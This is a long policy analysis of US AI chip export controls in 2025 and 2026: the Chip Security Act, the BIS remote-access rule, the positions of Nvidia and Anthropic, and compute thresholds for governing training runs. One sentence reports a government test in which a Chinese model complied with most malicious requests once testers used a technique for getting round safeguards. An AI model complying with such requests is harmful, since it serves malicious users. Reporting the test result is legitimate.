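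The deadlines also became longer, and some duties became optional.

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism for exported chips | Within 180 days | Within 1 year | Within 1 year |
| Reports of possible diversion or tampering | Compulsory, within 180 days | Compulsory, within 1 year | Optional, within 1 year |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
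| After that study | Secretary *must* require suitable ones within 2 years | Secretary *may* require them within 2 years | Secretary *may* require them within 2 years |

The March committee text required the secretary to issue a rule making companies report chips that fail to respond to a location check. Under the June amendment, the rule "may include" that requirement. The change matters because officials can investigate a failure only if somebody tells them about it.

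Huizenga's June amendment also weakened the bill's main requirement. The committee's version directed the secretary to require reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The amendment required only what the Commerce Department recommended in a study due 210 days after the bill became law. Commerce would then publish draft rules by day 270 and final rules within a year.

If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, chips could leave the United States without a security mechanism until the end of 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not be required until the end of 2030. At the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2025, smugglers could move another 280,000 chips to China before the first requirement began. Commerce could act before these deadlines.

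Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, explains the longer deadlines. The association may have lobbied for them, but a July 2025 House draft extended the first deadline to a year, months before the association's public statement against the bill in March 2026.

The June amendment addressed part of Nvidia's complaint about kill switches. The May 2025 bill could have made such a feature compulsory after a study. The amendment states that nothing in it directs the secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. But it does not forbid remote shutdown, and the secretary would still study ways to prevent "unauthorized use" and could make some of them compulsory.

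The amendment excluded gaming hardware and any chip inside the United States. Because of the second exclusion, it would not affect companies such as Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur, until they exported the chips they had bought.

A waiver addressed the fear of losing customers to Huawei. The secretary could suspend the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if existing powers could not deal with the volume of foreign chips on the market. Congress would receive 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. The secretary would have had difficulty producing that analysis in 2026, because Huawei's expected output was less than 4% of Nvidia's.

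### "Potentially infeasible"

On 3 March 2026, three weeks before the committee vote, John Neuffer of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which includes Nvidia, said that the association's members could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), he also called the features complex and costly, and warned that rushing to require them could undermine trust in American chips around the world.

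The label "untested" was mostly fair, because nobody had tried delay-based verification on thousands of chips whose owners had a reason to cheat. The label "costly" was much less fair, because researchers expected the landmark servers to cost little. The objection to "on-chip" mechanisms mostly stopped applying on 26 March, when the committee approved a text that also accepted audits and attestations.

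Nvidia had already confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, which undermined the claim that the checks might be infeasible. But Neuffer was speaking for the whole industry, and other chipmakers may not have had comparable software.

Bill Foster, the Democratic congressman who helped introduce the bill, said in November 2026 that Nvidia had been more positive in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarised his interview with MIT Technology Review, in which he said Nvidia's representatives had answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

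The account comes from one person who wants the bill to pass, and a remark in a technical discussion does not commit Nvidia to delivering a product by a deadline. The account is still believable because it fits the software Nvidia had demonstrated. The representatives may also have meant only that a chip could report its location, which is easier than securing that report against a smuggler with physical access to the chip. Foster said he had not asked them why Nvidia was not adopting such tools voluntarily.

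Foster also told the magazine that he planned a stricter bill for 2027. Under it, an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate, and a system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. This gives some support to Nvidia's warning that location checks would lead to remote control, because such a requirement is close to a kill switch and a leading supporter of the Chip Security Act proposed it before Congress had passed that act.

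In June 2026, six companies that disagreed with the association wrote to congressional leaders in support of the act, arguing that more reliable checks would bring faster export approvals and larger sales, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Both the May 2025 bill and the June amendment asked the commerce secretary to consider looser export rules for chips with approved security mechanisms, but neither guaranteed them.

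### From committee to the defence bill

By mid-July the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three bills, and senators planned to add them to the Senate's defence bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report that Banks posted on his website, said the three bills would be in the manager's amendment, a package of changes assembled by the senators in charge of a bill. The GAIN AI Act had entered the Senate's defence bill in a similar package a year earlier.

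The defence bill faced opposition in both chambers. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In the Senate, Democrats were using the bill to protest against the war with Iran (Picon, 2026, *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language*). The close House vote is weak evidence of how much support chip controls had, since both parties had backed them unanimously in committee in March.

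In early November news broke of Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. Lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that the news made the chip measures more likely to pass (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). On 30 November Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, said the defence bill should include restrictions to keep advanced American technology from China.

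Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the three bills in early December, which allowed negotiators to include them. He did so before he opened the Senate hearing on 3 December, so Huang's public testimony could not have prompted his approval. The Business Times credited the criticism of Huang with pushing lawmakers to back the package, but the unanimous committee vote in March and the Senate's plans in July came well before the scandal. The scandal probably sped up bills that already had broad support and made them harder to remove.

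### The November rule on remote access

While Congress was negotiating, the administration tightened the controls itself. On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect three days later. It covers renting chips to Chinese companies, which had been largely legal, and adds licence requirements for five countries. The official text uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence" because an executive order had changed the government's terminology.

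An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives a company from China or another embargoed country access to a "significant" amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP. In H100s, at 15,831 TPP each:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 758 H100s

Renting 1,000 H100s to a developer from Shenzhen would put a Malaysian company over the limit, but renting out 700 would not. Even at theoretical peak speed, 758 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁶ operations on 8-bit numbers, or about four years on 16-bit numbers. A Chinese developer therefore could not quickly train a frontier model on the chips that one data centre can rent to it without a licence.

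The obvious way around the limit is to rent 700 chips from each of several data centres. To prevent this, BIS counts data centres together if they share work over a network. Training one large model at several sites requires such a connection, so the rule should catch it if the operators admit to the link. Running finished models doesn't require one, so a Chinese company could still serve its customers from many small, separate rentals.

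The licence requirement also applies when a data centre changes its customers. A company in Jakarta that buys chips for Indonesian clients needs a licence if it later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese client, even though the original sale was lawful. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider each application individually, with no presumption of denial.

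BIS exempted recommender systems, which shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. This exemption could be hard to police, because a chip that ranks videos can also train a language model, and the data centre may have to rely on the customer to say what the chip is being used for.

The second part of the rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. The licence requirement closes the route that Megaspeed used as a nominally Singaporean company. India, where C4ADS traced some of the shipments that ended in China, is not among the five countries. BIS threatened to impose import restrictions and new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

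The rule also formally ended the AI diffusion rule, 18 months after BIS had announced its repeal. This removed the requirement for a licence to export the weights of frontier models. BIS kept the diffusion rule's exception for manufacturing shipments and the worldwide reach of its controls over chips made abroad with American technology.

The November rule is stricter than the diffusion rule it replaced in one respect, because it covers renting chips to run finished models as well as to train models above 10²⁶ operations. In most other ways it is much narrower. It has no national quotas, and it restricts rentals only when the customer is a company from an embargoed country. But all five countries that now need licences had also been capped under the diffusion rule. The administration had criticised its predecessor for treating friendly countries as second-class, and it was now singling out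 some of them, after large numbers of chips had gone missing in the region over the previous year and a half.

McGuire called the rule a positive step and noted that it also restored controls meant to stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung. Morrison Foerster warned clients that BIS had made "contestable" claims about whether some earlier rentals to Chinese companies had been legal. If BIS acted on those claims, it could pursue data centres for rentals they had thought were legal.

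The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. It is unusual for an agency to say this about its own regulation, and BIS did not explain it. The statement shows that part of the White House wanted tighter controls by November, ten months after Sacks joined the attacks on the AI Overwatch Act.

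### Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds

At the end of November, a day before Huang's closed interview with House members, Nvidia said that non-US neoclouds would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software would verify the identity and location of Nvidia's products for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia also said it was looking for a chief compliance officer from outside the company, who would report to Huang and the board.

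In August 2025 Nvidia had accepted location software only if the customer chose to use it and controlled it, but now a large group of customers had no choice. The announcement is better evidence than Foster's account that location checks are feasible, because Nvidia made it publicly and committed to something that BIS could inspect.

For the customers it covers, Nvidia's requirement is tougher than the Chip Security Act, which would let the commerce secretary accept an inspection or a signed statement instead of a technical check. It could also take effect sooner. But it leaves out much of what the June text of the bill covered:

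- *Other buyers.* The bill applied to data-centre chips exported to any foreign customer. Nvidia's requirement applies only to neoclouds, so a front company that claimed to want servers for its own business would apparently escape it. The buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly made that kind of claim.
- *Other chipmakers.* AMD and Intel have no obligation under Nvidia's policy.
- *Legal penalties.* Breaking the bill's rules would violate the Export Control Reform Act. A neocloud that ignores Nvidia risks its relationship with a supplier.
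- *A government record.* The bill would let the commerce secretary keep a list of every exported chip with its location and user, and compel companies to supply the information. Under Nvidia's policy the data starts with Nvidia, and BIS can audit it.

Older chips may be another gap, since Nvidia did not offer the software's signed check on the H100 and H200 when it released Fleet Intelligence.

Nvidia can also change its policy at any time, and it has a commercial interest in keeping its customers. McGuire argued that the Megaspeed case showed the danger of leaving export enforcement to private companies.

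In the same announcement, Nvidia said it trusted Congress, working with the administration, to set limits on "which chips can be exported to countries of concern and in what quantities". In September 2025 it had dismissed the thinking behind such limits as "doomer science fiction". Nvidia also said in the announcement that it had always supported "first and best access" to leading chips for customers in the United States and allied countries. That is hard to reconcile with its campaign against the GAIN AI Act, which was meant to give American buyers first access, although Nvidia could say that it had objected to the bill's method.

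Nvidia did not endorse the AI Overwatch Act or the Chip Security Act by name. By then it had little to lose from accepting limits on sales to China, since it had stopped shipping the H200 there two weeks earlier and was forecasting no data-centre computing revenue from the country. Nvidia changed its position between a scandal and two days of congressional questioning, which suggests that it was responding more to pressure than to argument.

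### The defence bill on 8 December

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and require businesses to track their chips to combat smuggling, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

It would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for the next 18 months, McGuire told Reuters. The June text set no fixed term for its ban. It required BIS to refuse all licences for restricted chips, and let the bureau change the thresholds only from two years after it sent Congress the AI strategy. The 18 months may be a shorter version of that waiting period, which would fit The Business Times's description of the ban as lasting "at least" 18 months. By mid-2028 Blackwell will be two generations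 old if Nvidia keeps to its recent pace, and pressure to allow its sale will probably grow, as it did with the H200.

The bill would also require the Commerce Department to control remote access to AI chips by licence. BIS had already done this in November, but it could withdraw its own rule, as it had withdrawn the diffusion rule. Only Congress could repeal a requirement written into law.

The Blackwell ban would turn Trump's existing policy into law, so the White House had less reason to fight this package than it had to fight the GAIN AI Act, which threatened sales the administration had just agreed to. As of 9 December, the House had not voted on the bill. The Business Times reported that Congress was on track to pass it within days, after which it would need Trump's signature.

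## 2025 to 2026: where the frontier developers stood, and why

Nvidia fought new limits on chip sales, while Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked for stricter ones. Anthropic defended the AI diffusion rule, opposed sales of the H20 and H200 to China, and welcomed the AI Overwatch Act. Frontier developers did not all act together. OpenAI and Google shared Anthropic's complaint that Chinese companies were copying American models. But in July 2026 they signed a letter about open-weight models along with Nvidia, and Anthropic did not.

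### Amodei's argument from scale

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to American performance at a lower reported cost, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. If good models needed few chips, restricting chips would achieve little. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that the controls had become more important:

1. A model's abilities improve steadily as its developer uses more computing power to train it.
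2. Better methods reduce the cost of reaching a given ability, by Amodei's guess to about a quarter each year.
3. Developers spend the savings on training stronger models, because those are worth more, so they keep buying chips.
4. AI that surpasses almost all people at almost everything will need millions of chips, and will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies will have the chips, but China will get them only if export controls fail.

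By this reasoning, DeepSeek's low costs were unremarkable. Matching a year-old American model should have cost about a quarter of what the original did, and Amodei judged that DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying R1, was weaker by a further factor of two. He therefore expected V3 to cost about an eighth as much without any breakthrough.

Amodei wrote that if China got millions of chips, both it and the United States would have powerful AI, and China might direct more of its talent and money to military uses. Without them, he argued, the United States and its allies would be ahead, and they might keep the lead because AI could help them build better AI. He wrote that the controls were not "a way to duck the competition" and that he did not want to deny China the medical and scientific benefits of AI. He also called for a ban on the H20, about three months before the Trump administration restricted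 it.

One of Amodei's predictions did not hold up well. He thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips might be physically difficult to move. Epoch AI's later median estimate was that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. At about $23,500 each, the H100 price implied by Anthropic's figures, those would be worth roughly $15 billion.

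### Anthropic's filings on the diffusion rule

In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House to close the H20 "loophole", according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). The company also wanted foreign governments to sign agreements against smuggling before they could host certain data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* contrasted this support for stronger controls with Microsoft and Nvidia's position.

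Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), dated 29 April, went further. The company "strongly supports" the rule, it told the Commerce Department, and any changes should be made while the rule stayed in force, because a delay would let Chinese companies stockpile chips. Anthropic recommended three changes:

- Countries under caps could obtain more chips if they had secure data centres and agreed to measures against smuggling.
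- The small-order exception would have a limit below about 1,700 H100s. Anthropic proposed no figure and suggested that the government's End-User Review Committee choose one.
- BIS would receive more money for enforcement.

A lower small-order limit would have addressed the rule's weak point, but the administration announced the repeal of the whole rule two weeks later.

Some of the evidence in Anthropic's comment was weaker than it looked. Citing Epoch AI, the company wrote that since late 2021 American developers had increased their training compute fivefold each year, and Chinese developers only threefold. At those rates, American training compute would grow about 4.6 times as much as Chinese training compute over three years. Anthropic presented the Chinese slowdown as an apparent effect of export controls. The controls may have kept Chinese growth slow, but they could not have caused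 it to slow in late 2021, because the first controls on AI chips came in August 2022.

Anthropic also wrote that by 2027 countries using older chips could face training costs ten times as high. It says chip performance doubles about every two years, so a tenfold gap would take around 6.6 years to develop. That roughly fits a buyer limited to chips like Nvidia's A100 from 2020, but not a Chinese buyer of licensed H200s, which have just over three times the A100's total processing performance (TPP).

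As an example of a major smuggling operation, the company cited 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million that went to China through South Korea. At about $226 each, they were almost certainly not AI chips for data centres.

### The exchange with Nvidia over smuggling stories

Anthropic summarised its comment for the public on 30 April in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025). The company called smuggling a major threat and mentioned documented cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It said smugglers had hidden processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed GPUs with live lobsters.

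Nvidia called Anthropic's accounts of chip smuggling "tall tales" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*). A spokesperson said American companies should innovate instead of claiming that "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" were smuggled in the ways Anthropic described. Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic replied that national security mattered more than any one company's interest, and pointed to the well-documented use of shell companies.

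Both stories were true, but neither involved AI chips. Chinese customs officers stopped a woman entering the mainland from Macau with 202 Intel processors and nine iPhones under a false belly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly*. Hong Kong Customs (2023) found 70 graphics cards and about 280 kilograms of live lobsters in the boot of a car. PC Gamer's *Two men are facing jail time after trying to smuggle GPUs* identified the cards as Nvidia Quadro K2200s, which were about ten years old. Customs officers valued the whole seizure at about 600,000 Hong Kong dollars, roughly the price of three H100s.

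Nvidia was therefore wrong to dismiss the smuggling stories as inventions, but right that they were a poor guide to how anyone would smuggle AI servers. Anthropic's words "processors" and "GPUs" were literally accurate, but readers would have assumed they meant the advanced chips discussed in the rest of the post. The argument about lobsters also drew attention away from the shell companies, for which Anthropic had better evidence. Prosecutors later alleged that Super Micro shipments reached China during the same weeks as that argument.

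### From the H20 to the AI Overwatch Act

Anthropic kept pressing for export controls after the diffusion rule was gone. When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed much of it but called strict export controls a crucial next step. That autumn the company supported the GAIN AI Act.

On 2 December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, praised the administration for withholding Blackwell-class chips from China and urged it to also withhold H200-class chips, whichever company made them. He compared loosening the controls to admitting China to the World Trade Organization, which he considered a historic mistake. President Trump approved H200 sales six days later.

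Amodei responded in January at the World Economic Forum in Davos, calling the decision "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The comparison depends on his forecast that AI will soon decide the military balance between countries. Someone who doubts the forecast will see an H200 as a powerful computer that, unlike a warhead, has many civilian uses.

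In May 2026 Anthropic's *2028* (2026) asked policymakers to act against chip smuggling, Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, and gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. BIS restricted the use of foreign data centres six months later. Then, in June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called pending bills such as the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act "a good first step" towards wider and tighter controls. He did not name the Chip Security Act, but this is weak evidence of his view of it, since he gave the other two bills only as examples.

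By September Amodei was proposing that developers slow their progress and that democratic governments seek to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not offer to relax the chip controls in return. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he described the aim as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

The clearest split among the developers was over models rather than chips. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched the best American models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies then signed an appeal urging Washington not to restrict open-weight AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. Amodei said he had never advocated a ban, and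 rejected the accusation that Anthropic wanted to protect its closed models from competition.

A company could sign that letter and still support export controls on chips. But by signing it, OpenAI, Google and Meta showed they were willing to side with Nvidia on a related question about competition with China.

The companies' positions on particular chip measures are harder to establish. Google and Meta had taken no position on the GAIN AI Act by mid-November 2025. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, responded favourably to Amodei's September 2026 plan for slowing AI development. Their response does not show that they agreed with Amodei about chips.

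| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI diffusion rule | Keep and tighten | | | | |
| Restriction on the H20 | For | | | | |
| GAIN AI Act | For | | No position by November 2025 | No position by November 2025 | |
| H200 sales to China | Against | | | | |
| Chip Security Act | | | | | |
| AI Overwatch Act and MATCH Act | For, as a first step | | | | |
| Limits on Chinese use of foreign data centres | For | | | | |
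| July 2026 letter against restricting open-weight models | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | Signed | |

A blank cell is not evidence that a company was silent or neutral. Companies can express their views in private, as Amazon did on the GAIN AI Act.

Google designs AI chips and also trains frontier models, so it does not clearly belong to either side of a dispute between chipmakers and developers. A rule that limited sales of Nvidia's chips could help one of these businesses and hurt the other, depending on whether the rule also covered Google's own chips and data centres.

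### Rivalry with China

Anthropic's main reason for supporting the controls was competition with China. It told the Commerce Department in April 2025 that the first nation to develop powerful AI would gain "a decisive strategic advantage". In its May 2026 paper, it also argued that authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish the population, and that powerful AI could replace these people, some of whom may refuse to do the work.

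Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replied that Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. He asked which abilities the lead would cover, how large it would have to be, how a slightly better model would bring military domination, and why models should matter more than factories, energy or alliances.

Figures in Chhabra's testimony strengthen this objection. He told senators that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and that its shipbuilding capacity was more than 200 times as large. He concluded that the United States had to protect its advantage in chips, the one important area where China was clearly behind. But if industrial capacity matters that much in a war, an American lead in AI might not be decisive.

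Anthropic's view is also difficult to disprove. The company said in May 2026 that tighter controls and action against copying might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. When Kimi K3 approached the American frontier two months later, a critic could say that the controls had failed. Anthropic could reply that Chinese developers had kept up through smuggled chips, rented chips and copied models, so the controls needed to be stricter. Both readings fit the event. If Chinese models stayed just as close after the government closed those routes, that would be much better evidence against Anthropic's view.

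### Time for safety work

A second argument was that a close race makes developers careless. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic wrote that if Chinese models were level with or just behind American ones, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without enough testing. Governments might also avoid safety rules for fear of falling behind.

The paper cited evidence that Chinese developers were less careful. As of the previous year, only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. In an American government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The difference is large, though the comparison covers one technique and a model from 2025.

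Anthropic did not give this reason in its April 2025 comment, which discussed American "dominance" and the danger of powerful AI in the wrong hands. This may be because it was writing to the Commerce Department, which was deciding on a national security rule. The two arguments still call for different behaviour, since a country that wants the largest possible lead should go as fast as it can, while one that wants time for safety has to give up some of its lead.

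In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) took the second course. He wrote that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make models follow human intentions. He thought a coordinated slowdown could provide that time without giving up the American lead. But chip controls on China do not slow the competition between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Amodei warned of a commercial "race to the bottom".

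### The copying of models

Anthropic's third concern was distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. According to Anthropic, Chinese companies opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. The company wrote that OpenAI and Google had also condemned the practice, so this concern was more widely shared than its views on chips.

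Chip controls are an indirect defence against distillation. A company needs some computing power to train on the copied answers, so a severe shortage would make distillation harder. But distillation also lets a company reach a given level of capability with fewer chips, so it is also a way around the controls. Blocking accounts is a more direct defence. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company with majority owners from China or other restricted regions, wherever it operated. Chhabra said no other frontier developer had gone that far.

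Thieves might also steal a model's weights. In its April 2025 comment, Anthropic asked for export restrictions on certain weights as well as on chips. BIS dropped the diffusion rule's version of these restrictions in November 2026.

### Do developers profit when Chinese rivals lack chips?

Nvidia accused Anthropic of manipulating regulators, and Anthropic did have a commercial interest in doing so. Karpf pointed out in September 2026 that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when it proposed slowing the industry down. A company in that position benefits from rules that hold back its competitors.

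Chip controls could help Anthropic by weakening Chinese developers that compete with it for customers, such as the maker of Kimi K3, and by leaving more chips for Americans. Anthropic's April 2025 comment supports the second point. The company wrote that American developers were short of computing power and that there were not enough chips to build both at home and abroad in the near term. It praised the diffusion rule for ensuring that "American firms" would do the building.

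The extra supply would have been small for most of this period, because Nvidia was selling few chips to China. Large H200 sales under the January 2026 policy would have mattered more. In either case, Anthropic would have shared the benefit with every other American buyer, including OpenAI.

Weakening Chinese rivals was probably worth more. But OpenAI and Google also sell access to closed models, so a cheap Chinese alternative threatens them in much the same way. If that threat alone determined a company's policy, they should have been as reluctant as Anthropic to sign the open-weight letter. The comparison is imperfect because the letter was not about chips and each company has other businesses to protect.

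Anthropic's position also had commercial disadvantages. It turned away Chinese-owned customers and quarrelled in public with Nvidia, which Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) described as one of Anthropic's major investors. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. These disadvantages make pure opportunism less likely, but they don't rule it out, because the lost customers may have been worth less to Anthropic than a setback for its Chinese competitors.

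Anthropic also risked less by criticising Nvidia than developers with fewer alternative suppliers did. Amazon had invested in Anthropic, and Amazon and Google were both increasing production of their own AI chips to meet demand from frontier developers. Anthropic's April 2025 comment cited Larry Ellison of Oracle's story that Musk begged Jensen Huang for more GPUs over dinner. Such dependence could discourage a developer from supporting rules that its supplier opposed, but it does not establish why any particular company stayed out of the dispute.

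### What chipmakers stood to gain

The same suspicion applies to Nvidia, whose financial interest is easier to measure. The H20 was on course to bring in about 15% of its quarterly revenue when the licence requirement stopped sales. Nolan quoted Huang warning members of Congress, shortly before the diffusion rule was due to take effect, that the industry was being "pushed out of China" and would have to retreat from the rest of the world too. Huang presented this as a national problem, but it was also a problem for Nvidia's sales.

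Nvidia still had a strong reason to want permission to sell to China in late 2026, despite its low sales there. If Beijing had admitted the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, they would have brought in about $18 billion, assuming a price of $30,000 each. That is more than 15% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to October 2026.

Smuggling gives chipmakers a more awkward reason to oppose location verification. Nvidia is paid when it first sells a chip, even if someone later diverts it, so effective verification could reduce its sales. The loss would have been limited in 2025, when chips were scarce and other customers would have bought them. It would be larger in a slump, when Nvidia might struggle to replace a front company's order.

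Nvidia accepted limits on exports only in November 2026, when it had little to lose. Anthropic supported controls more consistently, but that was much easier because the controls never threatened a comparable share of its revenue.

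## 2026: what the dispute means for preventing AI catastrophe by governing computing power

Members of Congress wrote the chip bills of 2026 to keep American AI chips away from China and other rivals. A government that wanted to stop anyone, including an American company, from training a dangerous model would need much more information about chips than those bills would provide. Location verification would provide some of it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, AI safety advocates were likely to ask next for location checks and outside safety audits, which together might set American AI back by about another 1%.

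### What a limit on training has to verify

Suppose that several governments agreed to ban any training run above a certain number of operations. To check that everyone complied, they would have to know:

- how many AI chips exist
- who holds them
- where they are
- what they are running

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides this work into three tasks. Inspectors have to follow new chips from the factory into monitored data centres, find existing undeclared chips, and make sure that no monitored data centre breaks the agreement. Failure at any one of these tasks could allow a banned training run to go ahead.

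The Chip Security Act applies to chips only after export, and deals mainly with where they are. But much frontier training takes place in American data centres. If a developer built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Texas, the act would require nothing of the developer.

If the developer built the same cluster in Norway, a location check could confirm that the chips were there. But the chips would send the same replies whether they were idle, running a model for customers or training a banned one. The November 2026 rule on remote access comes closer to regulating use, because it requires data-centre operators to know who their customers are, but it applies only to customers from China and other embargoed countries.

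### How many chips a large training run needs

Real training runs reach only part of the H100's peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of it, 100,000 H100s running for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) would perform:

100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

That is three times the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's 2023 executive order and the AI diffusion rule. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, uses the same figure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a thirtieth of the total in this example.

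A developer would need about 32,500 H100s to reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, or about 8,000 to reach it in a year. H100s run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so a developer who could train at that precision would need half as many.

Recent disclosures suggest that strong models need less computing power than many people assumed. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each used less than 10²⁶ operations, often much less. These included some models that had advanced the frontier. The run in the example would therefore be larger than most of Anthropic's, and a limit set at 10²⁶ would miss most of that year's Claude models.

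The amount also falls over time. If the number of operations fell to a quarter each year, as Amodei guessed that costs do, a 90-day run to match the model in the example would need fewer chips every year:

| Years later | Operations | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 |
| 1 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 25,000 |
| 2 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 6,250 |
| 3 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | about 1,560 |

After one year, the run would fall below the 10²⁶ threshold. After three years, a single buyer could have obtained enough chips under the diffusion rule's exception for small orders.

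backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called McCandlish's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. The post gave the example of Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for an international slowdown. As backslashN described it, Plan A would let researchers publish better training methods, on the assumption that inspectors were monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If much smaller clusters are enough, that assumption fails.

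Vladimir Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much computing power the more dangerous abilities require. McCandlish's statement covered only most Claude models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov guessed that the first version of Fable 5 might have taken 3 × 10²⁶, and that a developer using the better methods of 2026 would still need about 10²⁶ to match it. If these outsider's estimates are right, a limit on computing power can still hold back the strongest models, but developers could soon match last year's strongest without exceeding it. Governments could lower the limit each year, but they would have to monitor many more data centres.

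### Finding hidden chips

Nobody has a complete list of the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Chinese owners held another 1.12 million, and smaller companies and unknown owners held the remaining 3.36 million. If someone gathered 1% of those 3.36 million chips in one place, and they were as fast as H100s, the cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 87 days.

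Epoch AI had located far fewer chips. It had identified data centres housing 15% of the total, though it had looked only for large sites.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable for sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but say it might fail for smaller ones. A cluster of 8,000 H100s would be below that size but could still perform 10²⁶ operations in a year. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so the computing power of a 10-megawatt site is growing. Sales records, building permits and informants can also help find data centres, but small sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

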